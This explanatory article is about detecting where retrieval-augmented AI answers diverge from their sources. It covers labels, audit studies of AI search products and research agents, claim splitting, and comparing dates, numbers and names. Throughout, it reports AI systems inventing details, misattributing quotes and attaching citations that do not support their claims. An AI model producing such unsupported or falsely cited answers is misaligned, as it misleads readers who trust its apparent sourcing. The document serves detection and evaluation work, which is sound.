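# Detecting and Reporting Mismatches Between AI Answers and Their Retrieved Sources

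## What counts as a mismatch between an answer and its sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Search engines and customer-service bots work this way, as do the "deep research" agents that compile long reports with citations. Part of the appeal is that readers can check the answer against the documents. A mismatch is a detail in the answer, such as a date or name, that differs from the documents or appears nowhere in them. A detector is a program or model that looks for mismatches automatically.

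In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes a case he caught by luck. In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise a research paper, and the summary said that the paper dated from 2019 and proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper, *Rhyme and reason*, with Kirsten Jack and published it in 2018. *Rhyme and reason* describes poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, and interprets the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. Nobody measured memory, and Illingworth says that the 27% figure, "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked", is nowhere in the paper. If someone else had written the paper, he could not have told from the summary that anything was wrong.

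Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the paper or whether Claude could search the web, so it is unclear what sort of error this was. If the paper was in Claude's input, the summary differed from its source, and both the percentage and the year are mismatches. If Claude had only the title and its training to go on, it had no source text, and it made up the 27%. In either case, a detector could catch the errors only if it had a copy of the paper.

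### How the answer gets written

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a typical RAG system cuts the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the program converts it too and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. (Systems that work from the web send a query to a search engine instead.) The system then puts the question and the chosen passages, which are the source text, into one prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages. The model generates its reply from the prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

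At each position in that last step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token instead of copying from the passages. These probabilities depend on the passages and on everything the model absorbed in training. Usually the passages have the stronger influence, and the model produces the right date. But after the model has written a contractor's name followed by "led by engineer", some name has to come next. If the passages contain none, the model can produce a plausible one.

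*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives a real example. In the source text, a woman faced up to 15 years in prison. The answer stated that she faced 15 years and added that she was arrested on March 26, a date the source did not contain. A reader could not tell from the wording that the date was invented.

Mismatches also occur when the search step has found the right document. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RT4CHART* that models make unsupported claims even when the relevant evidence is in the prompt. Journalists working on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found that ChatGPT had credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair". The article ChatGPT cited correctly attributed the words to his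 economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which ran first in The New York Times, describes a similar case. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him among its inductees.

Researchers have not settled why models sometimes don't follow the retrieved passage. According to OpenAI research cited in the EBU study, standard training and testing reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. That would explain added details better than altered ones, since a model doesn't need to guess a name that is already in its prompt.

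### Supported, contradicted, absent

An invented case makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. Suppose the source text is this:

> The Harlow Bridge reopened on 14 March 2024 after repairs costing £4.2 million. The contractor was Denby Civil. The council paid two thirds of the cost.

And suppose the system answers:

> The bridge reopened on 14 May 2024 after £4.2 million of repairs by Denby Civil, led by engineer Maria Holt. The council paid £2.8 million.

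A *claim* is a single factual statement that someone can check on its own. The answer has two sentences but five claims, and each claim gets one of three labels. A claim is *supported* if the source text contains or implies it, *contradicted* if the source text contains something incompatible with it, and *absent* if the source text neither supports nor contradicts it.

| Claim in the answer | What the source text has | Label |
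|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened on 14 May 2024 | 14 March 2024 | Contradicted |
| The repairs cost £4.2 million | The same figure | Supported |
| Denby Civil did the repairs | Denby Civil as contractor | Supported |
| Engineer Maria Holt led the repairs | Nothing about who led them | Absent |
| The council paid £2.8 million | Two thirds of £4.2 million | Supported |

The last row is awkward because the figure £2.8 million doesn't appear in the source text but can be calculated from it, as two thirds of £4.2 million. Support can also be spread over several sentences. Yu and colleagues, whose labels are "entailed", "contradicted" and "baseless", use an invented policy on free trials. An answer based on it includes the claim that verified new users can get a one-time extension of seven days. It takes three sentences of the policy together to support this claim. One limits the extension to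 the free trial, another restricts it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third sets its length.

A mismatch is any claim that the sources contradict or do not contain, so the Harlow Bridge answer has two. Each depends on a *specific*, which is a date, number, name or other exact detail inside a claim. The *span* is the exact stretch of characters at fault. For the date, it is the eleven characters of "14 May 2024", only three of which are wrong. Locating the span matters because the answer's first sentence contains both mismatches and two claims that the sources support, about the cost and the contractor. A warning on the whole sentence would cast doubt on all four.

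A sentence can get every name and number right and still claim more than its source supports. Illingworth calls this an overclaim, and it is the error he now meets most often. For example, a summary may turn a correlation in the source into a cause. He cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries from ten AI models with the original scientific texts, in which most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did.

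Two ratios describe how well a detector performs. *Precision* is the share of its warnings that are right. *Recall* is the share of real mismatches that get a warning. For example, a crude detector might search the source text for each specific, character by character, and warn when it finds no match. On the Harlow Bridge answer, it would warn about "14 May 2024", "Maria Holt" and "£2.8 million". Two of the three warnings are right, so precision is 67%. Both real mismatches got a warning, so recall is 100%. The warning about "£2.8 million", the council's payment, is a *false alarm*, a warning on a claim that the source text does support. A detector that warned only about the date would have 100% precision but 50% recall, because it would miss "Maria Holt".

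Both ratios also depend on the material being checked. Here two claims in five are mismatches, a *base rate* of 40%. If the base rate were much lower, a detector that wrongly flagged the same share of good claims would produce mostly false alarms.

### Not in the source is not the same as false

The label "absent" means only that the passages do not settle whether Maria Holt led the repairs. She may really have led them. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that a statement can be correct and still count as unfaithful if the retrieved text does not support it. They have a practical reason for this strict standard. When a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority support, the company's current policy document determines the correct answer. What a model has learned about such plans in general may be right today and wrong after the next revision, and nobody can audit it.

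A false answer can also be supported by its source. If the council's own passage had the wrong date, an answer that repeated it would count as supported, because comparing an answer with its source cannot expose errors in the source itself. The New York Times report includes a less clear-cut real example, in which Google's system gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages that Google linked, one had no date, one was vague, and the third, a Wikipedia article, gave both 1986 and 1987, so it both supported and contradicted the answer.

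AI assistants sometimes conclude that a claim is false because a source doesn't mention it. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject from the Georgian broadcaster 1tv.ge and concluded that, "according to 1tv.ge", he had not. The broadcaster's reviewers in the EBU study called this a logical error. A detector would make the same error if it displayed "wrong" next to every claim missing from the sources. For Maria Holt, the most it can justify is "not found in the retrieved documents".

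### How often deployed systems do this

The closest study of a live product is by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building and checking AI models (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi ran questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions, through Google Search. It saved the AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of the results, and the exact fragments of web text that each overview cited. Oumi's own detector then labelled every claim. In early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 model generated the overviews, the sample contained 1,609 queries and 4,876 claims. The cited text supported 67% of the claims. About 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. An overview contains about three claims on average, so a failure rate of one in three per claim is enough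 to leave most overviews with at least one unsupported claim.

There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Oumi has a product to sell, and its hand check of the detector covered just 25 accurate overviews. A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection seems fair, because obscure trivia is a hard test. More important, nobody outside Google knows what text the model received. A claim missing from the cited fragment may appear elsewhere on the same page, or on a page that Google did not list. So the 33% measures how often a reader who follows the citation finds no support there, and the share that the model made up is probably smaller.

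Webb also reports evidence that the problem may not fade as models improve. In a small sample of 158 queries that Oumi could assess under both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

In the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions, which they had put to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. That figure covers more than unsupported claims, because it includes answers that gave no sources. Gemini also raised the overall rate, with such problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The broadcasters are parties to the dispute over how AI companies use their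 work, but they did report improvement. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any type fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

The best recent numbers for research agents come from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a PricewaterhouseCoopers study that tested 14 models on 130 research queries. The models ran inside an agent the team built, so the results describe the models rather than the vendors' finished products. A program paired each sentence of the agent's reports with its link and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. Among the leading commercial models, the share of sentences that passed ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

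The team also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, the agent could make. When the limit rose from two to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model with more passages in its input mixes up which fact came from which source. They may well be right, but their scoring method could also explain the drop. It checks a sentence against one linked page at a time, so a sentence that draws on two pages can fail against both, and longer searches presumably produce more such sentences.

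Other audits report different rates. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an audit called DeepTRACE, which found that citation accuracy in research agents runs from 40% to 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from a framework called FACT, which put accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Some of the spread reflects real differences between systems, but some must come from how the audits define a single claim, how much of the page the judge sees, and how they score doubtful cases (Onweller and colleagues count them as failures). No single rate deserves much confidence. But even at 94%, about one claim in seventeen lacks support, and a long report contains hundreds of claims.

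These figures are for models from 2025 and early 2026. By November 2026, Illingworth found things "much better now", though this is one person's experience. He almost never saw invented references any more, but encountered overclaims instead.

### Why a citation is not a check

Most of these systems attach links to their answers. Usually nobody has compared the answers with the linked pages, though the links make it look as if somebody has. In many systems the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of the sentence, and in others a program adds it afterwards. Neither process establishes that the page contains the claim.

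Sometimes the page an AI answer cites does not exist. In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools and reported the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that a Google search would trace to the original within its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. The tools have changed since, and the test measured whether they could identify an article, not whether a claim matched it,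 but it does show that a system can give a precise-looking reference to a page that does not exist.

Dead links are the easy case, because a program can find them by trying to open them. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all the links from commercial models worked, and most led to a page on the right subject. The trouble came one step later:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
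|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens one of GPT-5.4's links and skims the page will nearly always be reassured, but about half the time the page does not contain the claim. In the EBU study, reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". A long list of links can also be ceremonial. In an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one to a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. Citations raise readers' trust whether or not the pages support the answer.

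The Harlow Bridge answer would pass this sort of inspection. If a link followed its first sentence, the link would open, and the page would have the right bridge, contractor and cost. A reader would have to compare each claim with the passage to notice that the month doesn't match or that the passage doesn't mention Maria Holt.

A sentence can also be well supported but lack a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in research agents, labels sentences that the agent's material does not fully support separately from sentences that are supported but have too few citations or none. If the Harlow Bridge answer gave the £4.2 million figure without a link, that would be a missing citation, not a mismatch. The answer would need the link added, and a warning about the figure would be a false alarm.

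## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the passage for each

To compare an answer with its source text, a detector first needs a list of the answer's claims. Whole sentences are too large to treat as single claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check ChatGPT's short biographies against Wikipedia. The sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and about 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

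Min and colleagues addressed this by splitting each biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A language model did the splitting, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the percentage of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, they also built an automatic version, in which a second model judged each fact using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Many later detectors also split an answer into claims and then check each one, though most answers are less dense with facts than a biography.

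### Making the cut

The splitter is usually a language model prompted to write short statements that can each be checked on their own. Yu and colleagues cut the answer into sentences and have the model split each one. They don't show the splitter the source text, so the source can't influence how the claims are worded. A model may also use its own knowledge to correct an error in the answer, which removes the mismatch before it can be checked. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for every claim exactly as it appears in the answer, even if it looks implausible.

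Alternatively, a rule-based splitter cuts the answer at fixed points such as full stops and certain conjunctions. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can miss a boundary between claims that a person would see. The splitter that Mulakkayala and colleagues used left the invented March 26 arrest and the correct prison term, joined by "and", in one claim. Their checking model gave the whole claim a 0.00 probability of support, so deleting it also removed the correct prison term.

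A good split of the Harlow Bridge answer looks like this:

1. The Harlow Bridge reopened on 14 May 2024.
2. The repairs to the Harlow Bridge cost £4.2 million.
3. Denby Civil repaired the Harlow Bridge.
4. Engineer Maria Holt led the repairs to the Harlow Bridge.
5. The council paid £2.8 million towards the repairs to the Harlow Bridge.

Even this list drops the word "after", so it no longer shows that the repairs came before the reopening. That does no harm here, but splitting another answer might drop the word "because", and the causal claim would then go unchecked.

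A split that is too coarse might keep "The bridge reopened on 14 May 2024 after £4.2 million of repairs by Denby Civil" as one claim. If the passage gives the same bridge, cost and contractor but a different month, the model that judges the claim may still accept it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error, in which the system treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence.

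A split that is too fine might turn the last claim into "The council paid money" and "Someone paid £2.8 million". The source text doesn't contain that figure, and a claim that omits the council gives the judging model no cue to calculate two thirds of the total, so the result is a false alarm. Missing a false claim is worse. If the answer had said that the council paid £4.2 million, the split could produce "The council paid money" and "The repairs cost £4.2 million". The source supports both, so the check would miss the error.

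Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be cut down to "California exists". Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, avoid having to choose a stopping point by storing a core fact with its qualifiers attached. For the bridge, the core would be the reopening and the qualifier would be the date, so the checking model could reject the date alone. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two rival methods. With the largest Qwen model, its average error was 0.082, against 0.085 and 0.090 for the other two.

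### Making each claim stand alone

Once a claim is taken out of its sentence, its pronouns have nothing to refer to. *VERISCORE* (2024) gives an example from FActScore's splitter, which produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. A search program cannot identify whose credits to look for.

An unresolved pronoun can also make a false claim look supported. *Grounding*, a Stanford lecture by Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023), describes an answer that gave a phone number for AT&T and added that "this number" was available around the clock. Both sentences appeared in the sources, but the second was about a different number. The error becomes visible if the splitter replaces "this number" in the claim with the phone number given in the answer.

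Sometimes a claim is missing more context than a name. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, defends government regulation. Without that context, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could look false when checked against evidence that he opposes them in healthcare. Their splitter, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets so that readers can see which words the model added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

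The splitter must also keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". If the answer is that the bridge may close again next year and the splitter writes "will close", any warning from the detector will be about a claim that wasn't in the answer. Yu and colleagues preserve all of these. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prompts the model to keep dates, quantities, names and negation but leave out hedges. That seems risky, since a model could easily treat "may" as a hedge.

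Hand checks suggest that language models do this rewording well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense out of context. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), a legal expert accepted about 98% of the extracted claims, but that percentage doesn't account for any claims the splitter missed.

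### Leaving out opinions and advice

Some sentences should not be checked against sources. Datta and colleagues give the example "Sure! I can help you with that", which no source will support. Opinions and recommendations cause the same problem. FActScore's splitter extracted everything, including sentences like these.

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, has a separate step for removing content that can't be checked. A model reads each sentence together with the user's question and the neighbouring text, then discards the sentence, trims it to its checkable part or keeps it whole. For example, a good extractor takes the two numbers from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and drops "iconic".

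Next, the model looks for ambiguity. For example, a sentence might credit AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies without making clear whether each company did both. If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It then splits only the remaining sentences into claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences.

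| Method | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Claims that follow from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% |

DnD catches the most facts, but it also passes most opinions and advice on for checking. VeriScore rarely does that, but it misses nearly half of the facts. Claimify has the best balance, though Microsoft was testing its own method, and GPT-4o did both the extraction and most of the scoring. Claimify still misses about one in eight checkable details. A mismatch detector can't warn readers about a detail that was never extracted as a claim.

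Lists are a particular problem because a bullet point can be ambiguous on its own. For example, "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or a report of what a company has done. The line that introduces the list would show which, but it may lie outside the few sentences of context that the model is given.

### How the split changes the verdict

Experiments have given mixed results on whether splitting helps, even though simple claims should be easier to check than complicated ones. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) ran the same texts through several splitters and detectors. The texts included sentences from Wikipedia (the WiCE dataset) and longer ChatGPT answers (FELM). The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50.

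| Texts | Detector | Unsplit | VeriScore's split | FActScore's finer split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

On the short WiCE texts, AlignScore, the weaker detector, gained a little from the finer split, while MiniCheck lost nine points. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Splitting pays when

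accuracy on the pieces × (1 − *E*) > accuracy on the whole × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the error from one search for evidence and *E* is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for every piece. Take some invented figures and set *e* to zero. A weak detector that improves from 60% on whole texts to 75% on pieces still gains if *E* is anything below 20%. A strong one that improves from 88% to 92% gains only if *E* is below about 4%.

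Hu and colleagues tested the idea by lengthening the WiCE texts, and MiniCheck's loss from splitting disappeared, but they did not measure the two errors separately. Their detectors also had to search Wikipedia or Google for each piece. A RAG system already has the source text, so bad searches should affect it less.

Other results fit the trade-off. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's results and multiplied the cost by two to four. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped greatly with numerical claims, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which let a model reason at greater length, found that it hurt because some sub-questions led the model into side issues. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors differ in the size of claim they judge most confidently. One Llama model did best with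 single facts, and a smaller T5 model did best with about four facts at a time. Liu and colleagues found that a strong model did slightly better on short claims when they were not split, partly because a whole claim is rejected if any one fragment is.

These experiments mostly measure whether a whole text gets the right verdict. The case for splitting is stronger when a system has to locate the error, such as a wrong date. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to mark the errors in an answer directly, without splitting it or reading the source in sections. It was nearly as good as their full method at recognising faulty answers, with an F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.73 against 0.78, but at locating the faulty text it scored 0.08 against 0.40. *EvoTrustRAG* has a sensible stopping rule, which is to keep splitting a statement as long as its parts could receive different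 labels.

### Finding the passage

Once the claims are listed, the detector selects passages to compare with each one. Word overlap is the method that takes the least compute. A common version, TF-IDF, scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. It works well for names such as "Denby Civil", which few passages contain, but badly for paraphrases. For example, the claim "the bridge reopened" shares almost no words with the passage "traffic returned to the crossing in March".

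The source passage that overlaps most with a claim can still be a poor match for it. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a program to replace each unsupported claim with the source fragment that overlapped most. It replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu.

Embedding search, which is usually how the passages were retrieved in the first place, handles paraphrase better. But it measures how similar the subjects are, so a passage that dates the reopening to March will probably score almost as high for a claim that says May as for a correct one. That is fine if another program then reads the passage, but some systems use the similarity score itself to judge the claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, then uses the highest product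 to decide whether to keep the claim. This method could easily keep a claim that gives the wrong month.

Using only the best-matching passage also causes errors when the evidence is spread over several. Suppose the system has stored the three sentences of the Harlow Bridge source as separate passages. The best match for the claim about £2.8 million is "The council paid two thirds of the cost". The detector can't confirm the sum from that sentence alone, because the total is in another passage, so it labels a correct claim absent.

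Combining scores from separate passages doesn't solve this. The lecture by Datta and colleagues uses the formula 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, where each *s* is the degree to which one passage supports the claim. If two passages each hold half of the evidence and score 0.1, the combined score is only 0.19, whereas twenty irrelevant passages that score 0.05 each produce 0.64. Datta and colleagues suggest testing passages together when none is enough alone. Ten passages make 45 pairs, so this quickly requires a lot of computation.

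Reading the whole source for every claim avoids having to choose a passage, and Mulakkayala and colleagues do this to reach their verdicts. But checking thirty claims against a 10,000-word source means reading 300,000 words, and a model may overlook a small contradiction in a long text. Yu and colleagues therefore read the source in overlapping sections before they read it whole. The sections should not be too short, because with an overlap of five sentences, precision was 0.77 for sections of 25 sentences but 0.68 for sections of 15.

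Matching each claim to the right evidence may matter more than splitting the answer well. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 complicated Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the evidence for each. When a model received each smaller claim with its own evidence and correct label, its F1 on the whole rumours rose from 0.56 to 0.63. When it received the labels but the full set of evidence was repeated for every claim, the gain was too small to be reliable. The 0.63 is a best case because no working detector has the correct labels in advance. Without them, the model did slightly worse than with no splitting, even when the evidence was matched.

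If a source is only a few pages long, it makes sense for a detector to read all of it. For longer sources, the detector should fetch several passages per claim, with their neighbouring sentences, and check the claim against them together.

### From the verdict back to the characters

A verdict applies to a claim from the splitter's list, but the reader sees the original answer. To mark an error in that answer, the program needs the positions of the error's first and last characters.

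A simple text search can find a claim's character positions in the answer if the claim is copied verbatim, but it fails if the claim is reworded. For example, searching for "Engineer Maria Holt led the repairs to the Harlow Bridge" finds nothing if the answer says "led by engineer Maria Holt". Even with a rule-based splitter, Mulakkayala and colleagues could not find character positions for 1,005 of their 7,926 claims (13%).

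One solution, used by Yu and colleagues, is to record from the start which sentence each claim came from. The program then always has something to highlight, but it often highlights too much. On one of their test sets, only 40% of the highlighted characters belonged to errors that annotators had marked. Splitting the whole answer at once was about as accurate overall, but the program could not highlight anything because the claims were no longer linked to sentences.

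*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) has the splitter return a "span" along with each claim. If the prompt requires the span to be an exact quotation, the claim can be reworded freely for checking while the quotation still shows where it came from in the answer. A program should still confirm that the quotation occurs there, since the model can misquote. The checking model can narrow the location further by naming the faulty part, as TriQua's does. If it returns "14 May 2024", the program can find that date inside the quotation, but if it reformats the date as "May 14, 2024", the search fails and the program has to use the whole sentence, including the correct cost and contractor.

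## Comparing dates, numbers and names

Ordinary code can check dates, numbers and names by extracting them from a claim and its source passage, converting them to a standard form and comparing them. This takes very little computing power, gives the same result every time and shows exactly what differs, such as "May" in the answer and "March" in the source. A language model that checks the whole claim (see the next section) is slower and less predictable but can handle wording that code cannot.

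Comparing two numbers is easy once a program has identified them as referring to the same thing. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025), which looks for inconsistent figures in company disclosures, uses simple rules for the comparison and concentrates on the matching. A typical disclosure contains thousands of numbers, and therefore millions of possible pairs.

### Extracting the specifics

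A program can usually find numbers and dates by searching for patterns, such as a currency sign followed by digits. To find names, it needs a named-entity recogniser, a small model that marks people, organisations and places. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) describes a checker that uses both methods to test whether programs that make AI text sound human also change its facts. In the first validation, all 33 of the checker's flags were right, and it caught 35 of 37 altered details. When a different AI system audited 20 pairs of texts, the checker's precision was 84% and its recall was 93%. The audit also found two altered details that the checker had not extracted and so could not compare.

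Language models find more kinds of statement but can misread or invent a number. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) guards against this by having two models from different companies list the numerical statements in a scientific paper. Both must support each number with a quotation from the paper of at least eight consecutive words that contains it. A third model reads the quotation without being told what number the first two reported, and states the number it finds there. Code checks the statement only if all three models agree.

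### Dates

The usual standard form is year, month and day, as in 2024-03-14. Some dates can be read two ways, such as 03/04/2024, which is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Another date in the same document may show which order it uses, since 25/04/2024 can only put the day first. Otherwise the checker should keep both readings and report a contradiction only if neither matches.

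Partial dates are easiest to treat as ranges, so that "March 2024" runs from the 1st to the 31st:

| Source | Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | March 2024 | Supported | The source's date lies within the answer's range |
| March 2024 | 14 March 2024 | Absent | The answer adds a day that the source does not give |
| March 2024 | May 2024 | Contradicted | The ranges do not overlap |

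The meaning of "last year" depends on when someone wrote it. In a passage from January 2025, "the bridge reopened last year" means 2024. A checker that runs in 2026 and counts back from the current year would get 2025 and wrongly flag a correct answer. The system therefore has to store a publication date with every passage. If the answer contains "last year", the checker counts back from the day the model wrote it. Fiscal years need similar care, because a company's fiscal 2025 may have ended in January 2025.

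### Numbers and units

A number in standard form is a plain value with a unit. *Humanized but Still True?* treats $1.9 billion as equal to $1,900 million, and 3.5 percent as equal to 3-1/2 percent. UnitGraph Verifier, the checker in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026), also converts scientific notation to plain numbers and treats different names for a unit as the same, such as M and mol/L for concentration.

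Some conversions are unsafe. The scoring rules in *SciExplore* (2026), a test of research agents, convert grams to milligrams but treat 0.25 as 25% only where it is clearly a percentage. They count doubtful cases as mismatches, which is reasonable in a test but would produce false alarms in a product. Converting pounds to dollars requires the exchange rate for a particular day, so a source that gives an amount in pounds but no rate does not contain the dollar figure. Percentages and percentage points must also be kept separate, because an increase from 4% to 5% is a rise of one percentage point, or 25%.

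Sometimes the unit isn't printed next to the number. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about US company filings, including Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their shareholdings. Values on the form are in thousands of dollars if the manager filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on, so the same digits can represent amounts that differ by a factor of a thousand. In a table from another type of filing, Claude Opus 5.5 mistook dollars for thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million".

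### When "about 4 million" matches 4.2 million

Checkers differ widely on rounding. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of search agents, accepts rounding only when the two numbers have different numbers of digits, so 100 matches 100.1 but not 110. *Humanized but Still True?* counts any rounding as a change, and even counts the exact conversion of "two decades" to "twenty years".

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal, lets each application choose which of four kinds of match to accept. The value can be exact, it can match after rounding, it can use a different scale word (such as "K" for thousand), or it can lie within a tolerance. The last kind requires a qualifier such as "about" in the answer. If the source's value is *v*, the answer's number must lie between

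*v* − max(*δ*, *ρ*|*v*|) and *v* + max(*δ*, *ρ*|*v*|)

where *δ* is a fixed margin and *ρ* is a proportion. With *δ* at zero and *ρ* at 5%, a source value of 4.2 million allows anything from 3.99 to 4.41 million, so "about 4 million" just passes. At 2% it would fail.

Solatorio's rounding rule can accept a wrong answer because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the source gives growth of 5.7% and the application allows rounding to whole numbers, an answer of 6% passes, as it should. But an answer of 6.4% also passes, since it rounds to 6 too. It would be safer to round only the source's number, to the precision that the answer uses.

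A reasonable rule for general writing is to accept "about 4 million" if the source's figure rounds to 4 million and the two differ by no more than 5%. A source figure of 4.2 million meets both conditions, with a difference of 4.8%. Rounding alone would accept "about 1 million" for 1.4 million, and the 5% limit alone would accept "about 4.4 million" for 4.2 million. Other qualifiers depend on whether the source's figure is above or below the stated one, so 4.2 million is "more than 4 million" but not "nearly 4 million".

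The right tolerance also depends on the subject. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses, rounding to one decimal place for economic growth and approximate figures for journalism. Under the one-decimal rule, a plain "£4 million" would fail for the Harlow Bridge, because 4.0 is not 4.2.

### Names

Ignoring capitalization, punctuation and titles eliminates trivial differences between names. To match aliases, the checker needs a list that links, for example, "WHO" to "World Health Organization". Documents often provide this link by giving the abbreviation in brackets after the full name.

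Transliteration produces several correct spellings of one name, such as Zelensky, Zelenskyy and Zelenskiy. It is safer for a checker to store the known spellings as aliases and use spelling similarity only to find candidates for a closer look. If it accepted any two names that differ by one letter, it would match Iran with Iraq.

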